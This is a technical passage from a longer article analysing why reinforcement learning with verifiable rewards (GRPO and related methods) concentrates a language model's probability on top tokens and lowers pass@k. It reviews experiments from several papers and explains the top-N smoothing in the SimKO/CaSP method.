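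The net effect also depends on how often each update occurs. The model samples the top-1 token six times as often as the third candidate, so if every candidate were equally likely to lead to an incorrect response, the top-1 token would also be penalized six times as often. Those penalties would exactly offset the squeezing caused by penalties on the other candidates, just as the effects canceled for reinforcement. Penalties concentrate probability on average only when less likely tokens lead to mistakes more often than the top-1 token does. That is plausible for a competent model, but it depends on the model and the task, not on the sign of the update.

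The squeezing effect should also be milder in RLVR than in the DPO runs that Ren and Sutherland studied. In those runs, the rejected responses came from a fixed dataset and could be very improbable under the model. In RLVR the model samples its own responses, so training rarely penalizes very improbable tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 comes up about once in a thousand draws.

### Training on only correct or only incorrect responses

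Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two kinds of update experimentally. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses per problem. One run learned only from correct responses, each with a reward of +1, and discarded the rest. Another learned only from incorrect responses, each with a reward of −1. A third used both but multiplied the reward for correct responses by 0.1. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent:

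| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Correct only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

The model trained only on incorrect responses gained nearly as much on the first attempt as the GRPO model, and it kept the base model's pass@256 on MATH. The model trained only on correct responses lost 5.7 points of pass@256 on MATH. MATH provides the strongest evidence because the other two tests are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the ten-point difference between the correct-only and incorrect-only models at 256 attempts is three problems. The difference is also three problems on AMC23, which has 40.

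Entropy on the test set followed the same pattern. It fell quickly with correct-only training, stayed close to the base model's level with incorrect-only training, and declined gradually under GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, run in the mode that skips the long chain of thought before answering, correct-only training brought no improvement. Incorrect-only training reached 94.0 percent on MATH at the first attempt, compared with 93.9 percent for GRPO, and the two differed by at most 0.2 points at 64 attempts.

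Zhu and colleagues conclude that learning from incorrect responses preserves diversity. They give three reasons. First, penalties barely lower the probability of tokens the model is very confident in, so the model keeps its basic grammar and vocabulary. Second, penalizing a wrong token shifts its probability to the alternatives in proportion to how plausible the model already finds them. Third, the updates stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem.

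The second reason does not account for squeezing. Logits rise in proportion to the current probabilities, but a token's probability can fall even as its logit rises, as happens to the second candidate in the four-token example. Peng and colleagues make the same objection. The derivation by Zhu and colleagues also understates penalties on rare tokens, because it differentiates the sampled token's probability instead of its logarithm, which multiplies every push by p(y). A sampled token with a probability of 0.01 would then receive a push of only −0.0099. But the objective in their training runs divides by the recorded probability, which cancels the extra factor at the start of a round and makes the actual push −0.99.

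Zhu and colleagues report that performance declines noticeably when training only on incorrect responses continues for hundreds of steps, but not when correct responses are also included at a low weight. They suggest that stable training may require some reinforcement of correct answers, and that penalties alone could serve as a warm-up.

### The same gradient on average

The size of the difference between the two runs is odd, because Zhu and colleagues' two loss functions have the same gradient. For any one problem, the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect response add up to 1, so raising the first lowers the second, and the two losses differ only by a constant. If the model samples its responses from its current distribution and training weights them all equally, correct-only and incorrect-only training push the logits in the same direction on average, and by the same amount.

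The three-token example confirms that correct-only and incorrect-only training change the logits by the same average amount. In correct-only training, the model draws the first candidate 60 percent of the time, which raises its logit by 0.4, and the second 30 percent of the time, which lowers the first one's logit by 0.6. The average change to the first logit is 0.24 − 0.18, or +0.06. In incorrect-only training, only draws of the third candidate change the logits. These happen 10 percent of the time and each raises the first logit by 0.6, so the average is again +0.06. The second and third logits change by +0.03 and −0.09 on average in both cases.

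In GRPO, the shares of the update that come from correct and incorrect responses depend on how often the model solves the problem. If its success rate is m, a correct response has an advantage proportional to 1 − m and an incorrect one an advantage proportional to −m. Since the updates from correct and incorrect responses point the same way on average, incorrect responses supply a fraction m of the expected update. They therefore supply nine tenths of it on a problem that the model solves 90 percent of the time, but only one tenth on a problem that it solves 10 percent of the time.

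So the average direction of the gradient cannot explain why correct-only training lost so much variety. The cause must be in how real training differs from the ideal case.

Noise is a likely explanation for the difference between the two methods. In the three-token example, the gap between the two good candidates changes by +0.03 on average under both. With correct-only training, a single draw changes the gap by +0.7, −1.3 or 0. With incorrect-only training, it changes the gap by +0.3 one time in ten and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The standard deviation is about ten times larger with correct-only training. That method keeps moving probability between good alternatives even on problems the model has already mastered, where every update is noise. Incorrect-only training makes no updates on those problems, so the third reason Zhu and colleagues give holds up.

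Earlier research on simpler problems supports this explanation. In reinforcement learning, a baseline is a number subtracted from every reward, like the group mean in GRPO. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that it can change where training ends up. A low baseline makes most updates positive, so the learner repeats whatever it has just done and quickly becomes almost deterministic, which they call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most updates negative, so the learner keeps trying other actions for longer. For example, with rewards of 1 and 0, only correct responses produce updates if the baseline is 0, and only incorrect ones do if it is 1.

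They tested this with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, starting with a probability of less than 1 percent on the best action. They chose two baselines, equally far above and below the value that minimises the variance of the gradient, so that both gave the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best action, while some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. In a separate test with two actions and a baseline of −1, the share of runs that ended on the worse action rose with the step size, from 5 to 14 to 22 percent.

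These experiments used natural policy gradient, but Chung and colleagues saw qualitatively similar behaviour with the ordinary gradient. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a formal measure of the same tendency called the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of all other actions would vanish if the learner sampled one action forever. None of this research involved language models, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it for the runs of Zhu and colleagues.

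Several details of those runs also break the equality. Training split each batch of 1,024 problems into mini-batches of 256, so later updates used responses from a slightly outdated model. Clipping can take effect once the probabilities have moved. A token recorded at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in a round before its gradient disappears, while one recorded at 0.9 can rise to 1. In correct-only training, clipping therefore limits the updates that would spread probability but not those that concentrate it. This is consistent with the milder concentration that other researchers found when DAPO raised the upper clipping limit.

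The loss also divides by the length of each response. If incorrect responses are longer than correct ones, each of their tokens gets a smaller update, and the updates from correct and incorrect responses no longer balance. Averaging separately over the responses kept for each problem could have a similar effect, since rare failures on easy problems would then count for more. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

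The noise explanation implies that the advantage of incorrect-only training depends on problem difficulty. If the model fails on nine responses out of ten because of mistakes elsewhere, incorrect-only training makes nine times as many updates at a harmless fork as correct-only training, so it is noisier. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63 percent of the MATH test at the first attempt before reinforcement learning, which favours incorrect-only training. Peng and colleagues found that the method that gives correct responses little weight failed to train on logic puzzles that the base model rarely solved.

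### When positions share weights

A language model uses the same weights to produce the logits at every position of every response, so an update at one position also changes predictions at others. The analysis so far leaves out this effect by treating the logits at each position as independent.

Ren and Sutherland divide this influence into three factors. The first is the push at the trained position, which is the softmax gradient above. The second measures how similarly the network processes the two positions, which determines how much of the push carries over. The third converts the resulting change in logits into a change in probabilities at the other position, given the model's current predictions there. Their example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Training it on a 4 also raises the probability that it classifies a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but has little effect on its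 predictions for digits that look different.

Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, a preference that is harmless on some problems can spread to others where it does harm. If two methods both solve the easy training problems, losing the less likely one doesn't reduce accuracy on them. But it can also make the model less likely to try that method on a harder problem, where it might be the only one that works. The single-position analysis describes how the preference forms, but it can't be used to predict how far it spreads.

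When a correct and an incorrect response begin the same way, their updates at the shared positions partly cancel. After the texts diverge, the updates apply to different contexts and cancel less. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* argues that squeezing can then build up over a long response, and that the two kinds of update have opposite long-run effects: "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite". This is nearly the reverse of what Zhu and colleagues found.

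The thesis tests the claim with a small model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the token before it, using random training sequences in which all 16 tokens are equally likely. Training on positive examples alone flattened the predictions, while training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples made them more peaked. The way the tokens were chosen probably explains much of the conflict. Reinforcing uniformly random tokens pulls the model toward a uniform distribution, and penalising them pushes it away. In RLVR the model generates the tokens itself, so likely tokens receive most of the updates of both kinds and this built-in pull disappears. The experiment is therefore more relevant to DPO on a fixed dataset than to GRPO.

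Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied this kind of interaction in on-policy training by examining how individual gradient updates change the probabilities of other samples. Peng and colleagues consider the analysis valuable but object that it does not capture how such changes accumulate over a whole run, so they track the leading candidates throughout training.

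### What makes entropy fall

One relationship holds however the logits came to change, whether through an update at the same position or through shared weights. For a small change Δz in the logits at one position, the change in entropy is

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p(v), Δz(v))

The covariance is taken over the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. When the likelier candidates' logits rise more than the others', the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The formula follows from the derivative of entropy with respect to each logit, which Zhu and colleagues derive in an appendix for a different purpose. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of entropy loss during training on this covariance. Under the policy gradient, the change in a candidate's logit depends on its advantage, so entropy tends to fall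 when the tokens that are already likely also have high advantages.

In the three-token example, where the least likely candidate is wrong, the expected update changes entropy in proportion to −0.024. If the first candidate is wrong instead and the other two are right, the expected pushes are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06, and entropy changes in proportion to +0.081, so the same algorithm spreads the same probabilities out. This spreading would not continue indefinitely, because the second candidate would overtake the first to become the most likely token, and its lead over the third would keep growing.

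## Does concentration explain the loss of pass@k?

Peng and colleagues write that concentration on the top-1 token "directly explains" the loss of pass@k. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Training concentrates probability on the top-1 token.
2. Concentration makes repeated attempts alike.
3. Attempts that are alike solve fewer problems between them.
4. Keeping probability on the other leading candidates should therefore restore pass@k.

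There is good evidence that GRPO concentrates probability under common settings, but pass@k can also fall in runs without the usual signs of concentration. *The Invisible Leash* examined ProRL (a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a long GRPO run with extra measures to sustain exploration) and a DAPO-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B. Average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in ProRL and from 0.18 to 0.29 in the DAPO model. Yet with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, the first release of ProRL no longer solved 163 problems and newly solved 36, while the second no longer solved 175 and newly solved 48. A rise in average entropy does not rule out concentration at the token positions that mattered, however.

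### From one position to a whole response

To link concentration to similar attempts, Peng and colleagues calculate how many different tokens to expect when k attempts reach the same position. The chance that all k draws miss candidate v is (1 − p(v))ᵏ, so the expected number of distinct tokens is

Σ (1 − (1 − p(v))ᵏ)

with the sum running over the vocabulary. Eight draws from probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give about 2.77 distinct tokens. Eight draws from 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 give about 1.15. As the top-1 token's probability approaches 1, the expected number approaches 1 for any fixed k.

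According to the paper's abstract, this also happens "regardless of the sampling budget", but that is true only in the limit. With 256 draws, the second distribution gives 2.70 distinct tokens out of three possible. The proof bounds the expected number of distinct tokens in k draws by 1 + k(1 − p), where p is the top-1 token's probability. This guarantees a number near one only if 1 − p is much smaller than 1/k.

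The abstract also refers to distinct responses, but the result covers only a single position. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens and the top-1 token has a probability of 0.99 at every position. The response consisting only of top-1 tokens then has a chance of about 4 in 100,000, and 256 attempts will almost certainly produce 256 different texts. These texts may still all use the same method, because each contains only about ten tokens that were not the model's first choice, and most of those might just replace "so" with "thus". If a single early position decides the method and its top-1 token has a probability of 0.98, eight attempts will use 1.15 methods on average, however much their wording differs.

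Sampling settings can make attempts far more alike than these figures suggest. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would discard every alternative to a token with probability 0.99, so the response with 0.99 at every position would be identical each time. Peng and colleagues test their mathematics models with this setting and a temperature of 0.6, as Yue and colleagues did, but sample at temperature 1 during training. The tests therefore make some very likely tokens certain.

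Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, compared responses without regard to wording by reducing each one to its sequence of calculations and counting the distinct sequences among 64 attempts. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the share of distinct sequences fell from 78 percent in Qwen2.5-7B to 44 percent in its SimpleRL-trained version. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30 percent in this pair and by 41 percent in the 14-billion-parameter pair. So the attempts became more alike in method after training.

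Final answers also become more alike, but this is weaker evidence. *The Invisible Leash* found that the entropy of the final answers fell in every RLVR-trained model it examined, including the two whose token entropy rose. In the DAPO model, it fell from 1.61 to 0.61. But all correct responses to a problem share one answer, so higher accuracy alone lowers this entropy. If accuracy on a problem rises from 50 to 90 percent and the errors are spread evenly over five wrong answers, answer entropy falls from 1.50 to 0.49, even if the model keeps every correct method.

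### When similar attempts cost nothing

In Zhou and Li's benchmark comparison, the more uniform models solved as many problems after RLVR training as before. At 7 billion parameters, pass@64 was 75.4 percent before training and 76.0 percent after. At 14 billion, it was 77.4 percent both times.

This is less odd than it looks, since pass@k on a single problem takes no account of variety. What matters is whether the path that the attempts share works. Suppose a model chooses method A 70 percent of the time and method B 30 percent, and training shifts this to 99 and 1:

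| Which method works | pass@8 before | pass@8 after |
|---|---|---|
| Both, on every problem | 100% | 100% |
| Only A, on every problem | 99.99% | 100% |
| A on half the problems, B on the other half | 97% | 54% |

In the last row, pass@1 is 50 percent before and after concentration. Pass@8 falls because concentration raises the success rate on one half of the problems and lowers it on the other. For a given average success rate, average pass@k is highest when every problem has the same rate.

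One of Zhou and Li's examples belongs in the first row. A GSM8K problem gives the number of cookies a baker has left and asks how many he baked the year before. The base model worked backwards by arithmetic in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The SimpleRL model never did so in 64 attempts and set up an equation in 53. Both models solved the problem, and the lost branch was just another way of writing the same deduction.

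Many of the other token choices that training made rarer were worse than the ones it favored. When *Sparse but Critical* put about 31 base-model tokens back into each of the SimpleRL model's responses on AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 12.7 percent to below 4. Putting back about 181 per response cut the DAPO model's accuracy from 32 percent to below 4.5. Most of the restored tokens looked reasonable in context, but they still led to wrong solutions.

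After reinforcement learning, models do fail some problems that they could solve before. *The Invisible Leash* treats all responses that reach the same verified answer as one, so its counts of lost and gained "completions" are in effect counts of problems. The losses shrank with model size. Two 14-billion-parameter models each lost 23 of the more than 2,400 problems that their starting models could solve. One gained 8 problems and the other gained 16, and the difference between 23 losses and 16 gains could easily be due to chance.

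A comparison in the same paper suggests that the type of training matters, and not only the data. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by DAPO. The counts are of problems solved within 256 attempts:

| Benchmark | Imitation: gained / lost | DAPO: gained / lost |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 15 / 2 | 6 / 12 |
| Minerva | 28 / 18 | 12 / 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 / 25 | 25 / 61 |

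Imitation has an advantage here because the model can learn methods from the worked solutions that it would not have found on its own. The comparison therefore can't show whether DAPO lost the problems through concentration or in some other way.

### Solutions the model no longer starts

A model may miss a solution because it never starts it, or because it starts but can't finish. Concentration at forking tokens would cause the first kind of failure. Zhou and Li distinguished these failures using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A solver can list every solution, including those a model never writes.

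They grouped solutions by the first number and operation. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the group that begins "4 ×" includes 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. They then followed two training runs, PPO on Qwen2.5-3B and GRPO on its instruction-tuned version:

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.1% | 28.5% | 12.1% | 42.9% |
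| pass@256 | 59.6% | 38.5% | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts | 33.7% | 11.1% | 46.7% | 26.8% |

The PPO comparison starts at step 50 because the untrained model rarely followed the required format. The untrained model's pass@256 was only 22.8 percent, which was still lower than the trained model's at step 275.

The PPO run showed both harmless and harmful losses. On 58 problems, the average share of solutions the model found fell from 56 to 29 percent, but it solved every one of these problems at both checkpoints. It no longer solved another 33 problems, even with 2,048 attempts at each, and it solved no new ones.

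To find which tokens had lost probability, Zhou and Li measured the probability the model assigned to each token in correct solutions written by the solver. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50 before the first operator (making tokens about 90 times less likely) and by 0.28 in the rest of the solution (about 1.3 times less likely). The drop was largest at the first number, which helps to decide the group. Unfamiliar wording in the solver's text could explain part of the change, but not why the drop was largest at the first number.

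They then supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model continue. At step 275, this raised the rate of correct solutions within the chosen group from 1.8 percent to 21.2 percent. Some increase was inevitable, because the model no longer had to choose the opening itself. But given the same kind of opening, the model at step 50 succeeded only 11.3 percent of the time, so training had made it better at finishing these solutions while making it less likely to start them. For 28 groups that the model had used at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275, the success rate with the opening supplied was 47.5 percent at step 50 and 52.9 percent at step 275. That difference is within the margin of error, but the rate at step 275 is strong evidence that the model could still complete solutions that had disappeared from its own attempts.

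The test closest to pass@k used the 33 lost problems. Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into the model's own failed attempts. Of the continuations, 17.6 percent reached a correct solution in the chosen group, compared with 4.4 percent for random choices of the remaining steps. Without an inserted opening, no continuation reached a solution in that group, but 11.7 percent found another valid solution, so part of the recovery may come from restarting after a failed attempt. The openings also came from a solver, which gave the model information it would not normally have.

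In Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens remain after the opening, so most of the difficulty is in starting correctly. Solutions to ordinary math problems can continue for hundreds of tokens. When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that only the base model had used, it reached the right answer 85 percent of the time on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500. They also found that the model is less likely to finish correctly when more text remains, so on harder problems, failures to start correctly and failures to finish may both contribute to the loss of pass@k.

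*Sparse but Critical* gives some independent evidence that openings matter. The base and trained models' distributions differed most near the start of a response, less in the middle and slightly more again at the end. In its other swapping experiment, swapping in about 13 tokens from the SimpleRL model raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 5.3 to over 14 percent, slightly above the SimpleRL model's own accuracy. Because these scores are averages over 32 attempts, they show which tokens produce the gain in pass@1 but not which ones cause the loss in pass@k.

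### Would restoring the alternatives restore pass@k?

Gains from SimKO and CaSP would support the fourth premise, but other training methods offer a check that does not depend on the remedy. Peng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several ways and compared how far each concentrated probability. Entropy-Adv adds an entropy bonus to the advantage, and KL-Cov penalises drift from the earlier model. The last two columns give average pass@256 in percent, over all six benchmarks and over the three largest (MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench):

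| Training | Concentration relative to GRPO | All six | Three largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses only | Stronger | 72.5 | 74.2 |
| Entropy-Adv | Stronger | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| Forking tokens only | Stronger | 76.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO | – | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| KL-Cov | Weaker | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| Incorrect responses only | Weaker | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| Both, correct weighted 0.1 | Weaker | 80.2 | 80.5 |

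On the three largest benchmarks, every run that concentrated probability more than GRPO had a lower pass@256 than GRPO, and every run that concentrated it less had a higher one. The six-benchmark average seems to count against the explanation, because Entropy-Adv and training on forking tokens concentrated probability more than GRPO did, yet their average pass@256 was no lower. But the average gives AIME 2024, with 30 problems, the same weight as MATH500, with 500, and Entropy-Adv scored 9.4 points above GRPO on AIME 2024, a difference of about three problems.

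The pattern is striking, but the seven runs behind it also update on different responses and move the model different distances from where it started. A run that changes the model more might both concentrate probability and make the model lose the ability to solve some problems, without one causing the other. The size of the loss is also hard to explain by concentration alone. Under GRPO, the runner-up tokens became far less likely, but average pass@k across the six benchmarks fell only from 76.4 to 76.1. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, it rose slightly, from 68.9 to 69.5.

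Yue and colleagues recovered only a little of the lost pass@k by raising the temperature after training, which makes the alternatives more likely to be sampled. Zhou and Li got a similar result on Countdown, where going from temperature 0.7 to 1.0 raised the share of solutions found from 11.1 to 12.7 percent and lowered pass@1 from 27.8 to 26.4 percent.

Neither result is strong evidence against the explanation, because temperature affects every position. Suppose a useful alternative at a fork has fallen to a probability of 0.01. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 brings it back to about 0.09. But at routine positions where the wrong token had a probability of 0.001, the same change raises it to about 0.03, and only 4 percent of attempts get through 100 such positions without choosing a wrong token. Temperature also leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, so if training has changed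 which token ranks first, temperature can't reverse that.

Zhou and Li got a better result from a more selective change, mixing weights from step 50 into layers 20 to 28 of the later PPO model. This raised the share of solutions found to 15.2 percent, with pass@1 no worse than before at 30.5 percent. Drawing half the attempts from the step-50 model instead raised the share to 21.1 percent but cut pass@1 to 16.1 percent. The weight-mixing result shows that lost variety can be recovered without losing accuracy. But the share measures solutions found, not problems solved, and mixing weights changes much more than the probabilities at a few forks.

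### Training on problems already solved

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) argues that sharpening alone does not explain when a model loses coverage, because every RLVR update tends to sharpen the distribution. It attributes the loss to continued training on problems that can no longer add to pass@k.

If one of eight training responses is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 at that rate is almost 1. Further updates can make the model more reliable on the problem but cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, while they keep narrowing the distribution. The estimate is rough. A problem with a true success rate of 0.001 produces at least one success in eight attempts about 0.8 percent of the time, and its pass@256 is only 23 percent. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty by averaging over the success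 rates that would fit the eight results. Even so, about 97 percent of the remaining room to improve pass@256 is on problems with no successes.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. *The Invisible Leash* shows a similar late decline in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO. The model's pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0 percent to 86.5 by step 120 and to 79.7 by step 300.

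Training for too long cannot explain all of the loss, though. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the base model's pass@256 averaged 79.7 percent on the two benchmarks, so about half the total loss came in the first five epochs, while pass@1 was still rising quickly. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, pass@256 fell from 59.6 to 45.7 percent between steps 50 and 150, while pass@1 rose from 5.1 to 32.3 percent. Explaining these early losses requires the argument about individual problems.

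Chen and colleagues tested that argument by training only on problems with a particular number of successes in eight attempts. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. However, selecting problems this way also changes the balance of rewards and penalties. Their method scores each response +1 or −1 without comparing it to its group, so a problem with no successes produces only penalties and one with eight produces only reinforcement. Reinforcement would also do more harm under the concentration account, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The overtraining account also applies less fully to GRPO, which makes no update when all eight responses are correct.

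Stopping early gives clearer evidence that coverage can be preserved without changing how individual candidates are treated. When correct responses were given less weight, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7 to 77.4 percent and lowered pass@1 from 38.5 to 36.3. Chen and colleagues' own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights problems by how much they could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add little. Its pass@256 equalled the base model's on OlympiadBench and exceeded it slightly on MATH500 and Minerva, and by ten points, or three problems, on AIME 2025. Its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was 37.1 percent, compared with 39.6 for GRPO.

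The two explanations are compatible, since overtraining may lower pass@k by concentrating probability. But they lead to different remedies, either changing which problems the model trains on and for how long, or changing how each update divides probability among candidate tokens.

### A reward that gives no credit for variety

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) considers a reward of 1 for every correct response and 0 for every wrong one. A model that always writes the same correct response then gets the same score as one that spreads its probability over all the correct responses, so the reward doesn't favor either model.

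One natural goal for training is to remove the base model's wrong responses and rescale the probabilities of the correct ones. If five responses have base probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct, removing the other two and rescaling gives 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the base model of all distributions that produce only correct responses.

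The training objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the base model. In theory, the distribution that maximizes this objective approaches the filtered model as β approaches zero. But a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, so Dymetman compares two imperfect alternatives in an example with three correct responses. One alternative is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps those responses in their original proportions. The other is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single response. When β is below about 0.064, the second scores higher because its five-point advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for its greater divergence from the base model.

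Concentrated solutions are also easier to represent. To write one correct response every time, a model only needs to learn the next token at each step of one path. Matching the filtered model requires coordinated probabilities at every branch. Dymetman illustrates this with three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three tokens. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, so nine sequences are correct. In the model being trained, the prediction of the last token can't depend on the first. At β = 0.2, the model put 97 percent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97 percent on just one sequence. Collapse also occurred with a model that could represent the filtered distribution, because the early steps of training led it toward a single response. Dymetman presents the link to real language models only as a qualitative prediction.

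The analysis explains why the reward does not prevent narrowing, but not why pass@k falls. A model that always gives the same correct response to a problem has a perfect pass@k on that problem. Pass@k falls only if the narrowing spreads, through the shared weights, to problems where the favoured approach fails.

### What a decisive test would need

A stronger test would train several versions of a model from one checkpoint that differ, as far as possible, only in how much probability the leading alternatives keep at forking tokens. Each version would need repeated runs with different seeds, using the same problems and the same number of updates. If concentration causes the loss, pass@k should rise steadily with the amount of probability preserved, even among versions with equal pass@1. As a control, preserving the same amount of probability at routine positions instead should have little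 effect on pass@k.

The swapping method from *Sparse but Critical* could test the same claim without further training. Researchers would find problems that the base model solves in 256 attempts and the trained model doesn't. They would draw 256 new attempts from the trained model, letting the base model choose the token at a few early positions where the two disagree. They would also draw 256 new attempts from the trained model without swaps, because it will have failed some of these problems only by bad luck.

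Both tests should count solution methods as well as solved problems, to check that any gain comes from methods the model had stopped using. A solver can count the methods for Countdown, but for ordinary mathematics, people or another model would need to sort the solutions. The tests should also include sampling without top-p and at several temperatures, so that the sampling settings don't remove alternatives that training has preserved.

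Another run is needed to separate the effect of concentration from that of overtraining. It should keep training the model on problems it already solves, while holding the probabilities of the leading candidates at forking tokens close to their starting values. If pass@k still falls, something other than concentration at those tokens is causing at least part of the loss.

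## Sharing the reward among the leading candidates in correct responses

Peng and colleagues released their method on 17 October 2025 as SimKO (Simple Pass@K Policy Optimization), building their code on the software from Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Yi Ren, one of the five authors, had earlier named the squeezing effect with Sutherland. The 2026 revision of the paper renamed the method Candidate-aware Support Preservation (CaSP) but kept the same algorithm, changing only the variable names in the pseudocode.

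Top-N smoothing, the half of the method that deals with correct responses, gives a small part of the reinforcement to likely tokens that the model did not sample.

### From label smoothing to the top three

The idea comes from label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, which *Calibrating Segmentation Networks with Margin-based Label Smoothing* (2022) credits to Szegedy and colleagues in 2016. A classifier normally learns from a target that puts probability 1 on the right label and 0 on the others. Training toward that target always favours more confidence, so the network becomes overconfident, as *Class-Similarity Based Label Smoothing for Confidence Calibration* (2020) explains. Label smoothing keeps 1 − α on the right label and divides α equally among all the labels. With ten labels and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the right label and 0.01 for each of the others, so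 raising the right label's probability above 0.91 no longer reduces the loss.

In a language model, the sampled token replaces the right label, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens replaces the ten labels. At α = 0.01, each candidate would get one ten-millionth of the target, far too little for the model to keep sampling a plausible alternative. But the unlikely candidates would together get almost the whole 0.01. A model that matched this target would draw one of them about once every hundred tokens, so most responses would soon contain nonsense. Only about 4 in 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens would contain no unlikely candidates.

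Peng and colleagues therefore share α among the top-N candidates only:

target(v) = (1 − α) · [v is the sampled token] + (α/N) · [v is in the top N]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. For mathematics, α = 0.01 and N = 3. If the sampled token is among the top three, its target is 0.9933 and the other two get 0.0033 each. If it ranks lower, its target is 0.99 and the top three get 0.0033 each. The top-1 token then receives a little of the reward for a rare token, which slightly weakens an update that would have spread probability.

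### The modified ratio

In correct responses, top-N smoothing replaces γ, GRPO's ratio of current to recorded probability, with

γ⁺ = (1 − α) · γ + (α/N) · Σ sg(γ / γ⁽ⁿ⁾) · γ⁽ⁿ⁾

where γ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the same ratio for the rank-n candidate and the sum runs over the top N. The stop-gradient operator, sg, tells the software to treat what is inside it as a constant when computing gradients.

Suppose the sampled token's ratio is 1.10 and another candidate's is 0.90. The stop-gradient factor is 1.10/0.90, so that candidate's term comes to 1.10. Every term in the sum likewise equals γ, so γ⁺ has exactly the same value as γ. Its gradient is different:

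γ · [(1 − α) · ∇log p(sampled token) + (α/N) · Σ ∇log p(rank-n candidate)]

This is the gradient for the smoothed target, multiplied by the usual ratio. Peng and colleagues added the factor because a plain mixture of ratios would no longer correct properly for responses written by a slightly older version of the model. The factor fixes only the ratio's value. The update is still a biased estimate of the reward gradient because it reinforces tokens the model never sampled.

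The factor also affects clipping, which normally restricts rare tokens in correct responses more than common ones. With smoothing, clipping depends only on the sampled token's ratio. If the sampled token started at a probability of 0.99, its ratio can't reach the clipping threshold of 1.2, so clipping never blocks the share that goes to the other candidates.

In the pseudocode, the whole method takes a few lines:

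1. Compute the ratio for each sampled token.
2. Set w = 1 at positions whose entropy is above a threshold, and w = 0 elsewhere.
3. Compute the ratios of the top-N candidates, multiply each by its stop-gradient factor and add them up.
4. Where the advantage is positive, replace the ratio with (1 − αw) times itself plus αw/N times the sum.
5. In incorrect responses, increase the penalty on some top-1 tokens.
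6. Multiply by the advantage, clip, and compute the loss as in GRPO.

The threshold in step 2 is the 80th percentile, so smoothing applies only to the forking tokens, the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy. Alternatives at the other positions are mostly mistakes. If two alternatives each kept a probability of 0.0033 at all 1,000 positions of a response, only about 0.1 percent of responses would follow the top-1 token throughout. If there were alternatives at only 200 positions, 26 percent would. A response can depart from the top-1 token and still be correct, but applying the method to every token sharply lowered single-attempt accuracy.

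### A ceiling and a floor

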